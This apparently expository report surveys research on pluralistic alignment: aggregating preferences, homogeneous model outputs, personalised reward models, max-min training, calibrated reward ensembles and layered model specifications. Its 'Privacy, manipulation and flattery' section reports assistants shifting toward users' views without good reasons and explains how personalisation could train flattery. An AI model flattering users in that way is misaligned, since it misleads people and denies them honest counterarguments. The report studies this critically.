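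Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with a five-point scale, compared with 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with a yes-or-no rating. The training method mattered even more. When models learned from both toxicity and emotional awareness ratings, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model generate several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average, reduced it by only 0.020.

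The researchers looked for side effects. Changing whose toxicity ratings they trained on had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and changing whose emotional awareness ratings they trained on had no significant effect on toxicity. However, training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068 compared with no training, which was probably a welcome side effect. The researchers did not ask the raters whether they would accept the trained models' answers, so the study cannot show whether any answer was unacceptable to all of them.

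### Values missing from the options

People can only choose among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want with what models offer by surveying 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four responses to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. The researchers selected two responses to represent opposite values and a third to strike a balance between them. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

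One study compared people with 21 language models on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first contrasts religious and traditional beliefs with reason and social change, and the second contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy. In every country, people's choices spread widely around a balanced position. The models' English answers almost all favoured reason and autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's scores.

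That 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions, not the share who would accept the models' answers. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default answer, which may have made people seem further from the models than they were. Still, the result suggests that the models poorly represent many people's preferences, including some that a majority may hold.

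A second experiment shows how this can affect training. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt independently, only 15% of the sets included one that favoured traditional values, and 30% included one that favoured security. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

They trained models on both kinds of response set, using a language model as a judge that always chose the response closest to a particular value. Models trained on the ordinary responses expressed that value better than the original models about half the time, which is no better than chance, while models trained on the varied responses did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

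The judge tried to apply one value throughout, so there were no conflicting preferences to combine. Ordinary training still failed because the options rarely differed in the relevant way. Drawing responses from 21 different models did not solve the problem. The same judge scored the results, so the experiment shows that the models learned the judge's preferences but not that people would like their answers. The researchers have since used more varied responses to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries.

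### Similar answers from different models

Different developers' models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per model to each request. They measured similarity by comparing lists of numbers that represent each response's meaning. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

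These figures are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that the researchers found for randomly paired responses, but those pairs usually answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares responses that answer the same request with different ideas. Their typical similarity is 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. An effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

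When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. People may well do the same, since the metaphor dates back to ancient Greece. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models largely agree with one another about what is important in a text, but match people's judgements only weakly. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, warns against inferring too much from similar wording. For example, programmers can write code that looks more alike while still taking different approaches to a problem.

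All of these studies concern variety. A river is a perfectly acceptable metaphor for time, even if almost every model uses it.

### Other explanations for uniform answers

Combining people's preferences can favour bland answers, but several other steps in training could also make answers uniform.

One is how strongly developers optimise for the reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, training multiplies the original probability of each response by

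e^(s × reward)

where s is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a model is equally likely to give two answers and 55% of people prefer A. The reward model gives A an advantage of about 0.2, which has the following effect.

| Strength of optimisation (s) | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The reward model reflects an almost even split between answers A and B, but after strong optimisation the system rarely gives B. This reduces variety if everyone accepts both answers, but it disregards the preferences of 45% of people if they accept only B. Optimisation produces unintended behaviour only if the reward model gives a high score to something that everyone rejects.

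Longer responses are a less convincing explanation, at least for the metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues worded the request in five other ways, and all of them increased the measured variety. The wording that increased it most produced the shortest responses.

Much of the uniformity also appears before developers train on people's preferences. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested two families of models after each stage of training. The models' responses were already very similar after the stage that teaches them to follow instructions, and later training on preferences increased the similarity only modestly. For most requests, the average similarity between responses was above 0.7, although Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that this threshold alone means little.

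In a more direct experiment, Fortier and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions for the first time, using about 1,000 examples. One example compared time to a sandwich, and none compared it to a river. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, 48% of the model's answers used a river and none used a sandwich. The model learned the sandwich comparison only when the training data included five to seven copies of that example. Its preference for rivers therefore probably came from the text used in its initial training, not from what most annotators preferred.

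A model that gives uniform answers may still be able to give others. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less predictable metaphors, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly, and they could classify fewer of the answers.

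## Does a model fitted to each person do better than a shared one?

A shared chatbot that always gives answer A disappoints everyone who wanted B. Personalisation, which fits a model's behaviour to an individual's preferences or rules, could give each person what they want if the system can work out what that is. Systems often can in tests on simulated people, but with real people the best recent method correctly predicts only one or two more choices in every hundred than a shared model does.

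### Shared components, personal weights

Training a separate reward model for each person would usually take thousands of choices from each. Many methods instead assume that people care about the same few qualities and differ in how much each quality matters to them. The reward that user u gets when prompt x receives response y is then

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a list of scores for the response, one per quality, and is the same for everybody. The list w_u contains the user's own weights. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results.

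Suppose the two components are brevity and caution, each scored from 0 to 10. Two users ask whether yesterday's rice is safe to eat. Response A is "Yes, if you put it in the fridge." Response B also covers how quickly the rice should have cooled, how to reheat it and when to throw it away.

| | Weights (brevity, caution) | A (9, 2) | B (3, 9) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.8, 0.2 | 7.6 | 4.2 | A |
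| Second user | 0.3, 0.7 | 4.1 | 7.2 | B |
| Average of the two | 0.55, 0.45 | 5.85 | 5.70 | A |

A shared model with the average weights gives both users response A, which is wrong for the second user. No other shared weights would be right for both, because the users want different responses to the same question.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, apply this idea in four steps:

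1. Collect choices between responses from many people, recording who made each one.
2. Train a neural network to produce the component scores while estimating each person's weights, so that together they predict the choices. Nobody names the components in advance, so they may not match familiar qualities such as brevity.
3. Ask a new user 10 to 20 questions and estimate that user's weights, leaving the components fixed.
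4. Steer the language model towards responses that score highly under those weights, without retraining it.

Some questions reveal more about a user's weights than others. If the weights add up to 1, someone who prefers A to B must give brevity a weight above 0.54. A second choice, between responses scoring (8, 3) and (5, 9), shows whether the weight is above or below 0.67. But if one response is both briefer and more cautious than the other, the user's choice reveals almost nothing about the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' software therefore looks for the pair whose outcome is least certain, given the answers so far. Because people make mistakes, it estimates the most likely weights instead of ruling values out.

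With real users, GPT-4o steered in this way beat its default answers in 67% of comparisons. That figure alone does not show how much the personal weights helped, because steering the model towards answers most people like might also have beaten the default.

### A hidden summary of each user

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained one network to summarise a few of a person's choices as a short list of numbers, called a latent variable. A second network scores responses using both the text and this summary, without assuming that rewards are weighted sums. The first network also estimates how uncertain the summary is, which can help the system decide what to ask next.

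Their language tests used simulated users. In a test with two types of user, one always preferred the more helpful response and the other always preferred the more honest one. The method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, against 49.8% for a shared model. With four types of user, the method predicted 61.5% correctly and the shared model 53.5%. The researchers compare the amount of data the method needs to a survey of two to eight questions per person.

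The first gap looks large partly because the researchers removed every pair the simulated users agreed on. When two equally common users disagree about every pair, a shared model can be right at most half the time. So the test shows that the method can tell two very different users apart, but not how much ordinary users would gain.

Later tests by other teams were less favourable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) found that variational preference learning was slightly less accurate than a shared model on real people's choices. One known cause is that the summaries can collapse and stop carrying useful information about the individual.

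### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Both methods need to know which choices came from the same person. A method published in October 2026 can do without this information about the crowd. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, used it to control simulated vehicles and robots:

1. Train a network to summarise each recorded run of the machine as a list of numbers, without using anybody's choices.
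2. For each choice between two runs, subtract the rejected run's list from the preferred run's.
3. Find the main directions in which these differences vary. Keep the opposite of each direction too, because people may want opposite things.
4. Ask a new user some questions, and give the most weight to the directions that best predict the answers.
5. Train a policy to maximise the resulting reward.

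The users were simulated, and each cared about only one objective. In the kitchen tests, for example, one user wanted a robot to open the microwave and another wanted it to move the kettle. The table also includes a version of the method that was given the identity of the user who made each choice.

| | 2 possible tasks | 3 possible tasks | 4 possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per new user | 15 | 90 | 180 |
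| Choices predicted, shared model | 50.0% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| Choices predicted, anonymous crowd | 90.4% | 82.7% | 72.2% |
| Preferred task done, shared model | 27.4% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Preferred task done, anonymous crowd | 33.4% | 24.3% | 4.6% |
| Preferred task done, identified crowd | 83.4% | 79.9% | 66.1% |

With two tasks, the anonymous version predicted 90.4% of users' choices, but the robot trained with it did what the user wanted only a third of the time. A reward model can evidently rank recorded runs well and still train a robot poorly, which is a reason for caution about personalisation studies that report only prediction accuracy.

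Personalisation also did worse for one simulated user in a driving task, who cared only about avoiding collisions and lost a point for each time step spent in one. The policy from the shared model lost an average of 6.3 points over 30 steps, while the personalised policy from the anonymous crowd lost 20.5. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the recorded runs contained too few varied examples of careful driving.

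### The gain for real people

Lee and colleagues compare real and simulated people most directly. They use personal weights too, but estimate a range for each user's preferences instead of a single point. They fill gaps in a new user's data using patterns shared with other users. The table shows how well their method predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data.

| Test | People | Choices known per person | Shared model | Personalised model |
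|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse preferences | Simulated | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Real | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Chatbot responses (PRISM) | Real | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |

On PRISM, giving the model about ten of a person's choices helped it predict 1.4 more of the next hundred. In the first test, the shared model got 90.5% right even though the simulated people were meant to be very diverse, probably because each comparison paired a person's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. Four earlier personalised methods did worse than the shared model in that test. One of them, by Shenfeld and colleagues, scored 81.1%, but it apparently had to use choices already in the data instead of picking its own questions.

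Even a perfect model of each person would mispredict some choices, because people contradict themselves. If they repeated only 68% of their choices, as in the small experiment described earlier, the best possible accuracy would be between 68% and 80%. It would be 68% if people had firm preferences in some comparisons and chose at random in the rest, and 80% if they had an 80% chance of choosing their preferred option in every comparison. Personalised models therefore have room to improve on 61.6%, but much less than the gap to 100% suggests.

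Personalisation also made the predictions on PRISM less overconfident. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. That would help an assistant decide when to act on a prediction and when to ask.

### Predicting people from a profile

A system could avoid asking any questions if a description of the user were enough to predict their answers. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested this with 1,000 people from five earlier privacy studies, including the data-sharing experiment by Wu and colleagues. Nine language models received information about each person's experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, demographics. They then predicted how the person had answered up to ten questions, such as how acceptable it would be for relatives to see their mental health information.

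The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of the answers correctly with a profile of the person and 36.3% without one. Most questions had four or five possible answers. When the researchers also counted adjacent answers on the five-point scales as correct, accuracy was 62.7% with the profile and 62.3% without it.

Predicting the most common answer to each question was right 48.8% of the time. Flemings and Annavaram caution that comparing language models with this method is unfair to the models, because the method had access to everyone's answers, including those it was predicting. This advantage matters most when few people answered exactly the same question. In the two studies where everyone rated the same list of items, the method beat Gemini by only 1.0 and 2.7 percentage points. These results suggest that the profiles let a language model do about as well as guessing the most common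 answer.

On average, people's stated attitudes to privacy were less informative than their experience with AI, perhaps because people often share data despite saying they are worried. People with the most experience of AI were the hardest to predict. Larger models and longer reasoning barely helped, which suggests that the profiles lacked the necessary information. Wu and colleagues showed with their permission predictor that past decisions are a better source.

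### The case for personalising

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (June 2026), Gârbacea argued that developers should stop training for an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, a shared model will tend to be direct. These mismatches add up. If people split 60/40 on each of three independent qualities, only 22% (0.6³) are in the majority on all three.

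Gârbacea also cites evidence that shared models serve some groups worse than others. The models' answers are closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and Western people, and the models predict minority annotators' preferences poorly even when they predict the majority's well. On LaMP, a benchmark that includes writing text for a particular user, personalised models did 15% to 30% better than non-personalised ones.

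The LaMP result is encouraging but is probably weak evidence about choices between chatbot responses, since even a short sample of someone's writing reveals more about them than one choice between two texts. Gârbacea's claim that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off is too strong. It may be true when a system is given each person's preferences, but Lee and colleagues' tests show that a system that has to infer them can do worse than a shared model.

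Sparse data is a serious objection to fitting a model to each person. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues had about ten choices per person from which to estimate twelve weights. Methods can compensate by asking better questions, and Gârbacea proposes that a system should ask when it is unsure. They can also borrow from similar people, but someone with unusual preferences has few similar people to borrow from, so this partly brings back the problem that personalisation was meant to solve. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Lee and colleagues estimate that their method could calculate weights for a million users in under ten minutes, not counting the time to process the users' past choices.

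### Privacy, manipulation and flattery

A profile that predicts someone's choices can also reveal private information about them. Gârbacea notes that systems can infer political views, health or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. The proposed remedies are to collect less data, keep more of it on the user's own device, and let people inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned. But collecting less data will often make predictions worse. The anonymous method still faces this trade-off because it hides who contributed to the crowd's data but has to record the new user's answers.

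The same profile could help a company manipulate someone by showing which arguments or emotional appeals work on them. A system might also gradually shift what a person wants towards something profitable, then treat the new preference as the person's own. Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation. This reply is weak because a default that fits someone poorly does not exploit their weaknesses. Independent audits and a right to opt out are a better answer to the objection.

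An assistant can flatter users without anyone having bad intentions. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes an assistant that adapts to whatever view each user expresses. Suppose one partner in the small office thinks the business should monitor staff messages and the other thinks it should not. If the assistant agrees with both, its answers appear pluralistic when taken together, because they cover both views. But neither partner hears a reason to reconsider, and they may go into their next meeting more certain than before.

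Personal weights could make this worse. If one of the learned components happens to measure agreement with the user, and a user tends to choose agreeable responses, the method will correctly give that component a high weight. The user's choices would then train the assistant to flatter them, even if they would have rejected a rule requiring flattery.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100. On contested questions, both models often moved towards the user's view, and their revisions were seldom based on good reasons. The test was small and did not compare personalised with shared models, so it shows that flattery is already a problem, but not whether personalisation increases it. The researchers want assistants to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out when other reasonable views conflict with it, and change position because of arguments or evidence,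 not because the user insists. They accept that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that people will disagree about this too.

Shared models can also narrow the range of opinion. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The proposed compromise is to personalise an assistant but require it to keep showing users different views. Many users may want this anyway, since people who enjoy agreement can still want to hear other opinions.

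### Taste and limits that protect other people

Gârbacea's main reply to the safety objections is "bounded personalization", in which users can adjust some behaviour but not all of it.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Contested values, sensitive subjects, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms other people |

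For the first group, personalisation can settle a disagreement completely. PRISM respondents who mentioned the subject were almost evenly divided over whether a chatbot should behave like a human, and a setting could satisfy both sides. Respondents also disagreed about guardrails, but a setting cannot resolve this in the same way, because someone who wants guardrails to protect the public gains little from having them in their own chatbot if everyone else can switch them off.

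In the driving simulation by Kalra and colleagues, one simulated user wanted speed, another wanted to stay in the right-hand lane, and the third wanted to avoid collisions. On a real road, a car fitted to the first user would endanger people whose preferences were never asked for. More accurate personalisation would not protect them, because it would only make the car follow its owner's wishes more closely.

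A quality such as caution can be a matter of taste in one setting and a protection for other people in another. A user who will be the only one eating the leftover rice can reasonably ask for less caution, but if the user runs a restaurant, the customers bear the risk.

Personal weights are also a poor way to express a limit, because a weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. The second user cares mostly about caution, yet with that user's weights, a response scoring 10 for brevity and 5 for caution gets 6.5 overall, while one scoring 1 for brevity and 8 for caution gets 5.9. If caution must never fall below 7, the system has to reject the first response before it applies anyone's weights. A developer can set limits that no user can change, and some published model specifications already separate fixed rules from adjustable defaults.

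Fixed limits reduce the number of rules people have to agree on, but somebody still has to choose the limits. Gârbacea suggests setting them through open deliberation, with ways to contest the result. People may disagree about what counts as a matter of taste, as well as about the limits themselves. For example, a company might see whether to read staff messages as its own preference, while the staff think it affects them.

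### Several operators, one system

Personalisation works best when each person gets a separate output. If the partners in the small office share an assistant, it can draft short emails for one and detailed emails for the other, but it cannot both delete and keep a message in their shared inbox. Even if the assistant knew each partner's preferences perfectly, it would still not know what to do when they disagree.

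The assistant could follow whoever gives the instruction, but then a partner who says "never delete" would be protected only until the other asked for a deletion. It could instead require both partners to approve actions that affect them both, but this would interrupt them more often and give each a veto. Either way, the partners face the difficulty of choosing a rule for combining their preferences. Personalisation can still help by handling matters of taste separately for each partner, so that they don't have to negotiate them.

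A model fitted to each person can also fail if the assistant cannot identify who is using it. If the partners share a login, the system will treat their choices as one person's. If they have the same preferences as the two users in the rice example, its estimate may settle near the average weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and the second partner would get response A again.

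## What do pluralistic proposals offer instead of an average?

Personalisation cannot settle a disagreement between operators who share one assistant. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that represent or serve several sets of values instead of one. Some proposals keep the disagreement visible, and others change the rule for settling it.

### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three things a pluralistic model might do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works available by October 2026 and keeps the same three aims. Its example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

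| Aim | What the model does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access | Does it cover the positions that people support? |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a requested perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility | Does the answer follow that perspective faithfully? |
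| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, such as 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Do the shares match? |

In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. Developers may then exclude some answers, for instance on safety grounds. A window that is too wide creates false balance, so the researchers suggest that models also state how much support each answer has.

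Wu and Bodhwani add that a developer must say whose judgements define success: a whole population, a country or a subgroup. They measure Overton pluralism with two fractions:

coverage = supported positions presented / all supported positions

validity = supported positions presented / all positions presented

A model that presents two of the three positions on car-free streets, plus one that nobody holds, scores 2/3 on coverage and 2/3 on the share of its presented positions that people hold. Scoring only coverage would reward a model for listing every conceivable opinion.

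Steering a model toward a group's views must make its answers more accurate, not just change them. Suppose 60% of a group supports car-free streets and a model's default estimate is 50%. When told to answer as the group would, the model estimates 90%. The estimate has moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 10 to 30 percentage points.

Total variation distance, a common measure for comparing distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If people split 70–20–10 over three answers and a model splits 70–30–0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A perfect overall match can also hide large errors about groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group support a plan, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

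Ordinary training may work against the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers with survey data before and after developers trained the models to be helpful and safe. For Google's Gemma, the distance between its answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons, although the models are now old.

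*Whose Alignment?* (2026) argues that operators who want different things for their own organisations are mostly asking for steerability. In one of its tests, models whose decisions were similarly accurate differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. An operator who checks only the decisions could therefore miss that a model is applying somebody else's policy.

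### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train one shared model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, instead of the average. They look for the policy π (the model's probabilities of giving each response) that maximises

min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r_u(x, y) is the reward that group u assigns to response y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and responses, and min_u picks the group with the lowest average. KL measures how far the model has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving.

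Suppose response A is worth 1 to 80% of people and 0.1 to the rest, while response B is worth 0.7 to the first group and 0.6 to the second. A has the higher average (0.82 against 0.68), but max–min selects B because its worst-off group gets 0.6 instead of 0.1.

The method starts from people's choices between responses, with a record of who made each choice:

1. Divide people into a fixed number of groups and train a reward model for each. Move each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeat until the groups settle.
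2. Find the group that gets the lowest reward from the current language model.
3. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, then return to step 2.

In a small test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while max–min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

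A larger test used GPT-4 both to simulate two groups of users and to judge the results. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's for one of the three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max–min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

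The fairest comparison is with the top row, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe splitting the users evenly before max–min training. Compared with that row, the second group gains 8 points on 50 prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

A more basic weakness is that identifying the worst-off group requires scores that are comparable across groups. Choices reveal only the gaps between a group's scores, so adding 100 to all of them would fit its choices equally well, but the group would then never count as the worst off. Max–min training is also unstable and takes a lot of computation, according to *MPO* (2025).

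Developers do not have to choose between the average and the minimum. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that score a response by

(average of v^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where v is its value to each person. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the worst-off person's value. At α = 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, B already beats A by 0.68 to 0.63. Somebody has to choose α, and no amount of preference data says what it should be.

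### Several reward models in proportion

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted ensemble of reward models. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A.

If 70% of people prefer A to B, a single ranking with A on top implies that everyone does, a squared error of 0.09 (0.3²). Two reward models weighted 0.7 and 0.3 can match the split exactly. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict 70%, but a chatbot trained hard to maximize its scores would almost always give A, as an earlier section explained.

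The method needs several people's choices for each pair, but not their identities. Developers train a first reward model on the share of people who chose each option, train another on the remaining error, adjust the weights and repeat. On four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of people, two to four reward models matched the shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could. The benefit tapered off at around six reward models.

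Developers can then train a language model on each reward model and use the set in three ways, one for each aim. The system can show or merge all the models' answers, use the model that fits a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

The main weakness is that the method ignores who made each choice. Many different mixtures of opinions produce the same shares, so the reward models in the ensemble need not resemble any real person. Matching the shares for choices between two responses also does not guarantee the right shares when people pick a favourite from a longer list.

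### Inferring a group's values from coherence

Other researchers try to find out what a group wants without asking its members much. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, rely on the fact that a person's position on one issue tends to make some positions on related issues more likely.

The method takes the name of a group and a list of questions with possible answers. It starts with random answers and changes them one at a time, mostly keeping changes that make the answers easier overall for a language model to predict from one another. The final questions and answers are put in a prompt as examples, and a chatbot then answers new questions as the group would. The table compares this method with using the group's actual majority answers as the examples.

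| Test | Inferred examples | Human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Opinions of US Democrats, Republicans and independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferences of four types of chatbot user | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Free-text answers on US politics (score out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

When the researchers made the inferred answers less coherent but just as accurate, accuracy on the two opinion tests fell by about 8 points.

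The method did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, the researchers added real survey answers to the four questions where the inferred answers were least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%. When they added answers to four random questions instead, it reached 42%.

These opinion tests treat the most common answer in a group as the right one, so they cannot show whether the method represents people who disagree with their own group. Coherence is also a doubtful goal for a group. As the example of the three operators and the backup showed, a majority's answers to linked questions can contradict one another even if every member is consistent, so maximising coherence could replace an answer the majority gave. Mahbub and colleagues also acknowledge that the method draws on patterns in online text, which poorly represents regions with little internet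 access.

### Drafting principles in public

People can also agree on principles before anyone trains a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a "constitution", and trained a model on it. This produces a list of rules that anyone can read and one model that is supposed to follow them.

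The public sees the rules more clearly than it would see thousands of annotators' choices, but it controls neither the rewriting of the statements nor the training that follows. Four researchers rewrote the statements, which can change what a statement requires. *C3AI* notes that earlier work had not checked how closely models trained this way follow each individual principle.

Drafting also takes time and expertise. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) proposes AI agents that stand in for people with different perspectives during policy drafting. 746 participants preferred a simplified version of this process to one with a single AI. Their preference is not evidence that the agents argue as the people they represent would, and the paper warns against using agents to replace human participation.

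### Finding the safety rules that everybody shares

People with different goals may still want to avoid the same dangers. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract such shared limits from ordinary choices between recordings of behaviour, without asking anybody to state them. They assume that each person's reward has two parts:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

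Here, s is the situation, a is the action and z is the person. The shared part is 0 for safe actions and a large penalty, −K, for unsafe ones. If K outweighs anything a person could gain from the task, everyone prefers any safe recording to any unsafe one.

A developer could add a reward model trained on the crowd's choices to the reward for a new task. But that model also learns what the crowd's members personally wanted, especially if one of them supplied most of the data. Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead:

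1. Summarise each person's choices, as Poddar and colleagues do for personalisation.
2. Train a skill, meaning a way of behaving, for each kind of summary.
3. For a new task, train a controller that selects a skill at each moment and maximises only the new task's reward.

If every skill avoids what everybody penalises, the controller should avoid it too. The table shows averages over six environments with simulated robots and simulated preferences.

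| Training | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus the crowd's reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills from the crowd (two versions) | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Told the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The method removed at least 97% of violations with a modest loss of reward. In a much simpler language test, with one query and three types of response, the safety cost fell from 0.24 to zero and the task reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

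All of this depends on people sharing the rule. The annotators in earlier sections often disagreed about what was harmful, and randomly flipping some simulated choices made the robots less safe. One contributor who did not share the rule could supply an unsafe skill, and the controller would have an incentive to use it, since ignoring safety earned 46% more reward than obeying the true rule.

### Fixed limits, defaults and preferences

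AI companies' published rules handle disagreement mainly by giving different people control over different things. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command", in which every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the one with higher authority applies when two conflict. OpenAI uses "developers" for the companies and individuals who build products on its models, whom this report calls operators.

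| Layer | Examples | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | No help with making a bomb | Only OpenAI |
| Defaults that protect trust | Truthfulness, objectivity | Developers and users, but only by explicit instruction |
| Defaults of style | Tone, length, format | Developers and users, including through hints in the conversation |

If a user asks the chatbot to roast them, it should normally do so, because the rule against abuse is only a default. OpenAI has few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, and reserves them for things like catastrophic risk, physical harm and breaking the law.

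Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure. Anthropic sets a short list of absolute limits. Companies that deploy Claude can change many defaults within Anthropic's rules, and users can make further changes where those companies allow it. A company may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

In both cases, the model's developer decides what belongs in each layer. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company also takes public feedback, including from the study of about 1,000 people described earlier, but the public has no vote. OpenAI's staff report that they often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely.

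Layers remove many conflicts with little downside, since a shop can have a formal chatbot while a games company has a rude one. But they work by ranking people's roles, so they can't resolve a conflict between two people with the same role.

### What the three operators would get

The three operators have the same role, but each forbids a different power: reading private messages, sending messages or deleting files. A majority vote gave their assistant all three powers, and the strictest-rule policy gave it none.

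| Mechanism | Powers the assistant gets |
|---|---|
| Max–min training | All three or none, depending on how much a forbidden power costs |
| Calibrated ensemble, one draw per task | One operator's two powers, or else all three or none |
| Calibrated ensemble, one draw per action | Any combination, including all three 30% of the time |
| Drafting, with a vote on each power | All three |
| Drafting, with a vote on "no more than two powers" | At most two, but not specified which |
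| Shared safety rules | All three, unless the operators also share a rule about combining them |

Suppose each power an operator wants adds 1 point to that operator's score, and each power they forbid subtracts c points. Granting all three powers gives every operator 2 − c points, and granting none gives every operator 0. Any other combination leaves at least one operator worse off than the better of these two options. Max–min therefore grants all three powers if c is below 2 and none if c is above 2, although no operator chose either. The result is better if the operators forbade a power only to stop the assistant from having all three, because any two powers then give everyone 2 points and max–min selects a pair.

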